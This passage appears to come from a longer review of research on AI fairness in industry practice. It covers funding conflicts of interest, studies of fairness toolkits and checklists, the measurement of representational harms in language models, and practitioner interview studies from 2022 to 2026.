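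Another objection concerns the researchers' employer. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that companies create a conflict of interest when they fund research on their own products. They were criticizing FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, where neither of Madaio's studies appeared, but their argument applies to any company that pays for research on its industry. Funding can influence which questions researchers choose even when their methods are sound. The tobacco industry, for example, supported research on heredity and cancer, which did not threaten its business. A survey respondent quoted in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) said that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research".

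Madaio and colleagues disclosed that they lived and worked in the United States, mainly in industry, and had years of experience working closely with AI practitioners. Two of the five were academics who had been interns in industry during the study. The researchers acknowledged that their backgrounds may have affected who agreed to take part, what they asked and how they interpreted the answers. They called for studies by people outside industry and academia, such as community groups and government agencies.

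The conflict of interest remains despite being disclosed. But the findings do not make the industry look good, so the study's omissions are a greater concern. The researchers spoke to staff but not to the people whom the systems served badly. As in the 2019 study, they also promised not to identify the companies, though outside researchers might have had to promise the same.

Researchers outside industry also report that companies give this work low priority. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI, a broader field that includes fairness. More than 120 mentioned low priority. Only 32 of the 161 studies (about 20%) had an author from industry, so at least 88 of those that mentioned low priority had none. However, several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, and academic authors may have undisclosed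 industry ties. In a neighboring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the papers it examined had industry ties, but only one in five of all the papers disclosed any.

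## 2022–2026: tools in use and harms from language models

By 2022, companies had published several fairness toolkits and checklists, so researchers could study what happened when practitioners tried to use them. Companies were also starting to build products on large language models, which generate text. Harms from these products were harder for practitioners to measure than a classifier's errors, because generated text can stereotype or demean a group in many ways.

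### Toolkits and the work around them

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched people use Fairlearn, which Microsoft Research originally developed, and IBM's AIF360. The researchers, who included Holstein, worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Cambridge. They looked for practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Forty-one people responded and 11 completed the study. Each built a model to predict which Portuguese secondary-school students needed tutoring, then spent an hour exploring the toolkits and applying one, thinking aloud throughout.

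The toolkits influenced which problem people chose to solve. Seven participants first planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Five switched to sorting students into categories when they saw that the toolkits supported this better. This switch can discard information that matters for tutoring. If the pass mark is 10, a model that predicts only pass or fail gives the same prediction for a student heading for a 9 as for one heading for a 2.

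Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. This often fails because other data about a student can reveal the same information, a possibility none of the seven considered. Most participants also copied code directly from the toolkits' examples. A one-hour session encourages haste, but in an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered a question about this said they would also look for the fastest available solution at work.

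Fairness work involves many roles, but toolkits mostly serve engineers working alone. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Madaio, a co-author, began the work at Microsoft Research before moving to Google. The researchers found that a few motivated people explained fairness to colleagues in other roles, usually without recognition. One engineer wrote training materials in their spare time, which the company later gave to all new employees.

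Practitioners also attached fairness to procedures their companies already required. One company had repeatedly rejected a team's fairness checklist, so the team added fairness questions to the privacy assessment required for every product before launch. One product manager scored features for fairness from 1 to 10 because engineers dislike low scores. Participants used these tactics because they worked, but many saw pitfalls in reducing fairness to a score. Two who had relied on privacy procedures wanted separate fairness assessments once their companies were more willing, and one of them doubted that the current arrangement could last.

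### Fitting the checklist to a team

The 2020 fairness checklist was meant for any AI product, so each team had to adapt it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how practitioners do this by interviewing 13 of them from seven organizations, mostly large technology companies. In interviews of about an hour, participants described a recent project, changed the checklist to suit their work and sketched how their team had adapted it or would adapt it. Only three had already used this checklist, so most of the evidence is about what people expected to do.

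Participants wanted to change the checklist's items and their order. A data science manager in health care, who had used a different checklist, described adding items about patient privacy. Others wanted to skip stages or to group items by theme instead of by its six phases. Several wanted to build the checklist into privacy reviews or project-management software. Madaio and colleagues warned that a privacy review might crowd out fairness, and that project software often treats tasks as one-time work, but teams need to return to fairness throughout a product's life.

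Some items were hard to turn into tasks. A policy adviser loved a question about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

Discussing the checklist could still help teams avoid arguments later. The health-care manager's team talked early about whether a model should include race or gender. If someone later objected to including this data, the manager could remind them that the team needed it to measure disparities.

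Participants disagreed about who should be responsible for this work. Most expected product or project managers to adapt the checklist, because those managers already handled other compliance tasks. It was less clear who would decide whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a product that did badly. A cloud architect said, "We don't have a clear owner of this." One product manager wanted a trained adviser with the authority to approve each project. The health-care manager preferred a "grassroots" process and feared that people would treat a compliance officer's checklist as "busywork".

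Without an approver, the checklist depends on people using it in good faith, as the health-care manager acknowledged, but requiring approval gives teams a reason to write whatever will gain it. An adviser who also examined the product would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, but most participants felt that their teams, and often their organizations, had nobody with enough expertise.

There is little public evidence of how widely teams use the checklist. The three earlier users worked on health projects and public-sector prediction, and Madaio and colleagues did not name their employers. Microsoft's page for the checklist project lists the 2020 and 2024 papers but gives no figures on use inside the company. In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as a sign that practitioners now build fairness checklists into their routines. The paper is weak evidence for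 that, because only three of its 13 participants had used the checklist and all 13 already had experience of fairness work. The review has broader evidence about toolkits. Studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about them, while several since 2023 describe teams using and modifying them.

### Twelve people who measure representational harms

Teams that use a checklist to look for stereotyping still need a way to measure it. Some interviewees in the 2019 study had complained that fairness metrics did not fit products such as chatbots. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues investigated whether practitioners could use the measurement instruments that researchers had published since then. Emma Harvey did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, and her co-authors included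 Wallach and Chouldechova.

A measurement instrument can be a dataset, a metric, a benchmark (a dataset combined with a metric), a tool, or a set of instructions for people who label text. The benchmark StereoSet, for example, contains prompts that might lead a model to produce stereotypes, and metrics for how far it does so.

Between June and August 2024, the researchers held one-hour interviews with 12 people who evaluated chatbots, search engines and other systems built on large language models. Six worked at large technology companies, three at AI startups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a nonprofit. An earlier paper on the same interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), gives some additional counts.

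The interviewers first asked people how they measured representational harms and why they had rejected particular instruments. The interviewers then asked about seven qualities they had chosen from their own experience and a review of earlier research.

| Quality | What it requires of an instrument | Effect on participants' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | It measures what people think it measures | A main reason for rejection |
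| Specificity | It suits the particular system, its uses and its setting | A main reason for rejection |
| Interpretability | People can understand the results | Usually considered after validity and specificity |
| Actionability | People can act on the results | Usually considered after validity and specificity |
| Reliability | Similar uses give similar results, especially over time | A concern, but nobody reported rejecting an instrument for it |
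| Scalability | It can handle a growing workload | Rarely decisive, except for measuring live systems |
| Extensibility | People can adapt it to other systems, uses and settings | Nobody reported considering it explicitly |

Validity and specificity came first because an instrument that lacks either is of little use, even if it gives consistent results. Harvey and colleagues suggest that participants rarely considered reliability because they had already rejected the instrument on other grounds. Another possible reason is that unreliability is hard to notice unless someone repeats the test, which a busy team may never do.

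Participants gave examples of invalid instruments. One examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words related to gender. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had a couple of rows that made no sense, which cast doubt on the rest. Several said that instruments did not clearly define the concept they were supposed to measure.

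Even well-made instruments did not always fit the system being tested. One participant's team had to write its own tests because its product was for the workplace and existing tests covered ordinary chat. Another participant said that a dataset of racial stereotypes helps only if those stereotypes are likely to appear in the system under test. Representational harms make this problem worse because the evaluator has to know which groups a product might harm in a particular culture, and how.

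No more than two of the 12 participants used the same public instrument. Some variety is expected because many instruments exist and the participants worked on different products. More importantly, five participants said they could not use any public instrument because of problems with usefulness.

Half of the participants distrusted public benchmarks and datasets under any circumstances. Developers of large language models seldom disclose their training data, so a model may have been trained on the benchmark itself. Some participants found suitable public benchmarks but used them only as inspiration for private ones. A private benchmark is less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot check its quality.

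### Barriers to using a good instrument

Some teams could not use an instrument even when it might have helped. Three of the 12 participants mentioned data licensing or security. One had promised customers not to share their data outside the company, which made public tools risky. Another recreated a dataset because company rules did not allow the original. Two participants lacked time to search for existing instruments. One of them thought suitable resources "probably exist", but said their team usually made its own.

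An instrument also had to fit how a company worked. One startup tested its language-model system much as it tested other software, with a small set of cases it had to pass before release. The participant from that startup wanted "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything", but it was unclear how to choose them from a large benchmark.

Scores were often hard to interpret. One participant said that "you end up with a number" and then someone has to decide when it becomes a problem. Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to reduce. That makes sense for a team with little time, but it means that harms with no known remedy are the least likely to be measured.

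Participants also faced less commercial pressure to measure representational harms than, for example, quality of service. Some of their colleagues thought that models trained to behave well would produce openly demeaning text too rarely for it to be worth measuring. Even if they were right, a model can cause representational harm without openly demeaning anyone. The researchers' interview guide gives the example of a system that lists only men when a user asks for talented soccer players.

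Speakers of less common languages probably face further difficulties. One participant considered developing an instrument in a European language with few digital resources but dropped the idea because few people were likely to adopt it. The researchers interviewed only in English, and their participants mainly evaluated systems in English.

### Defining the harm first

Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define a concept precisely before they build anything to measure it. The advice comes from measurement theory in the social sciences, which divides the work into four steps: defining the concept, building an instrument, using it to obtain measurements, and examining whether the definition, instrument and results are valid. The researchers think designers of instruments for representational harms often skip the first step.

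Stereotypes show why the definition matters, since they can be negative, neutral or flattering. In an invented example, a chatbot's answers contain 100 stereotypes, 40 of them negative, and a detector finds 36 of the negative ones and 6 of the others. It finds 90% of the stereotypes that matter to a team concerned only with negative ones, but 42% for a team concerned with all of them. A team cannot tell whether the detector suits its purpose unless the designers state which definition they used.

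The researchers also draw on pragmatic measurement, a field that aims to make clinical research more useful in practice. They want designers to publish the range of scores an instrument gives on known datasets, and to explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with one of 0.8. They also want designers to make instruments open source and build them from separate parts, so that a company can run them on its own computers and substitute its own data, which could reduce security and licensing problems. Testing on private data would also make it less likely that a model had already trained on the test.

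These proposals address validity more directly than the other obstacles. A better definition won't give a team more time or a commercial reason to measure stereotyping. The researchers also say that practitioners must recheck validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context, which adds work for people who already have too little time. Their recommendations are based on the interviews and on earlier research in other fields, and they did not test redesigned instruments with product teams.

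The researchers sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview. Potential participants often declined because of confidentiality agreements, and some who took part skipped questions for the same reason. The researchers stopped interviewing when several conversations in a row had raised no new challenges, which suggests they had found most of the problems familiar to people like their participants. But people who had used public instruments without difficulty had less reason to volunteer, so the researchers warn against using the interviews to estimate how common the problems are.

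### Interviews from outside the group

In two studies from December 2025, researchers asked practitioners about fairness and bias more generally. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* drew on 26 interviews about projects in 23 countries. Its sample is much more international than Harvey's, whose participants were all in North America and Europe. Most of the 26 interviewees worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, and seven were AI or machine-learning researchers by job title. The study did not systematically record company size, so it is unclear how many worked for large technology companies.

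Many of the obstacles participants described were familiar, including unbalanced data, unclear definitions of fairness and tight deadlines. Participants also often gave fairness a lower priority than a model's performance or missing features. The study focuses more than the Microsoft studies on how teams turn a concern into a written requirement that developers can implement and test. A developer given only the rule that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly" would not know what to measure. Participants documented and interpreted such requirements inconsistently, which is another reason to define fairness first.

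For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed practitioners in North America about the causes and effects of AI bias. The dissertation is weak evidence because it gives inconsistent numbers of participants: nine in most places, ten in a table and eleven in another passage. Its participants also described companies that put speed ahead of ethical review, and they placed more emphasis on developers' psychology. One said, "Developers want to believe in their models," and thought this trust made faults harder to see. Malone-Gawu had chosen cognitive science as part of the study's framework in advance, which may partly explain the emphasis.

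A team may fail to act on a bad result because it cannot tell what caused it. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) who built products on large language models, mostly ones developed by other companies. Their teams collected evidence of failures but often could not tell whether the cause was the instructions given to the model, the documents the system had looked up, or the model itself. The study was not specifically about fairness, but the same difficulty would affect a team that found stereotypes in its chatbot's answers. Changing the instructions might help, but it would not fix the source of the problem if the stereotypes came from the documents.

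Many of these teams relied on "vibe checks", in which people try a system and judge informally whether its answers seem right. Van der Maden and colleagues see this as a necessary way to adapt to unpredictable models and want researchers to help teams make it more systematic. Informal checks of fairness have the same weakness as small user studies, and the people who try the product may not know which answers other groups would find demeaning.

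FATE members Barocas, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan contributed to the 2026 review, which covers 161 studies published up to August 2025 and contains no new interviews. In it, Deng and colleagues report growing evidence that generative AI has widened the gaps in practitioners' knowledge. Practitioners struggled to decide what counted as a fair output when a system could produce a huge range of answers and it was unclear which groups those answers might affect.
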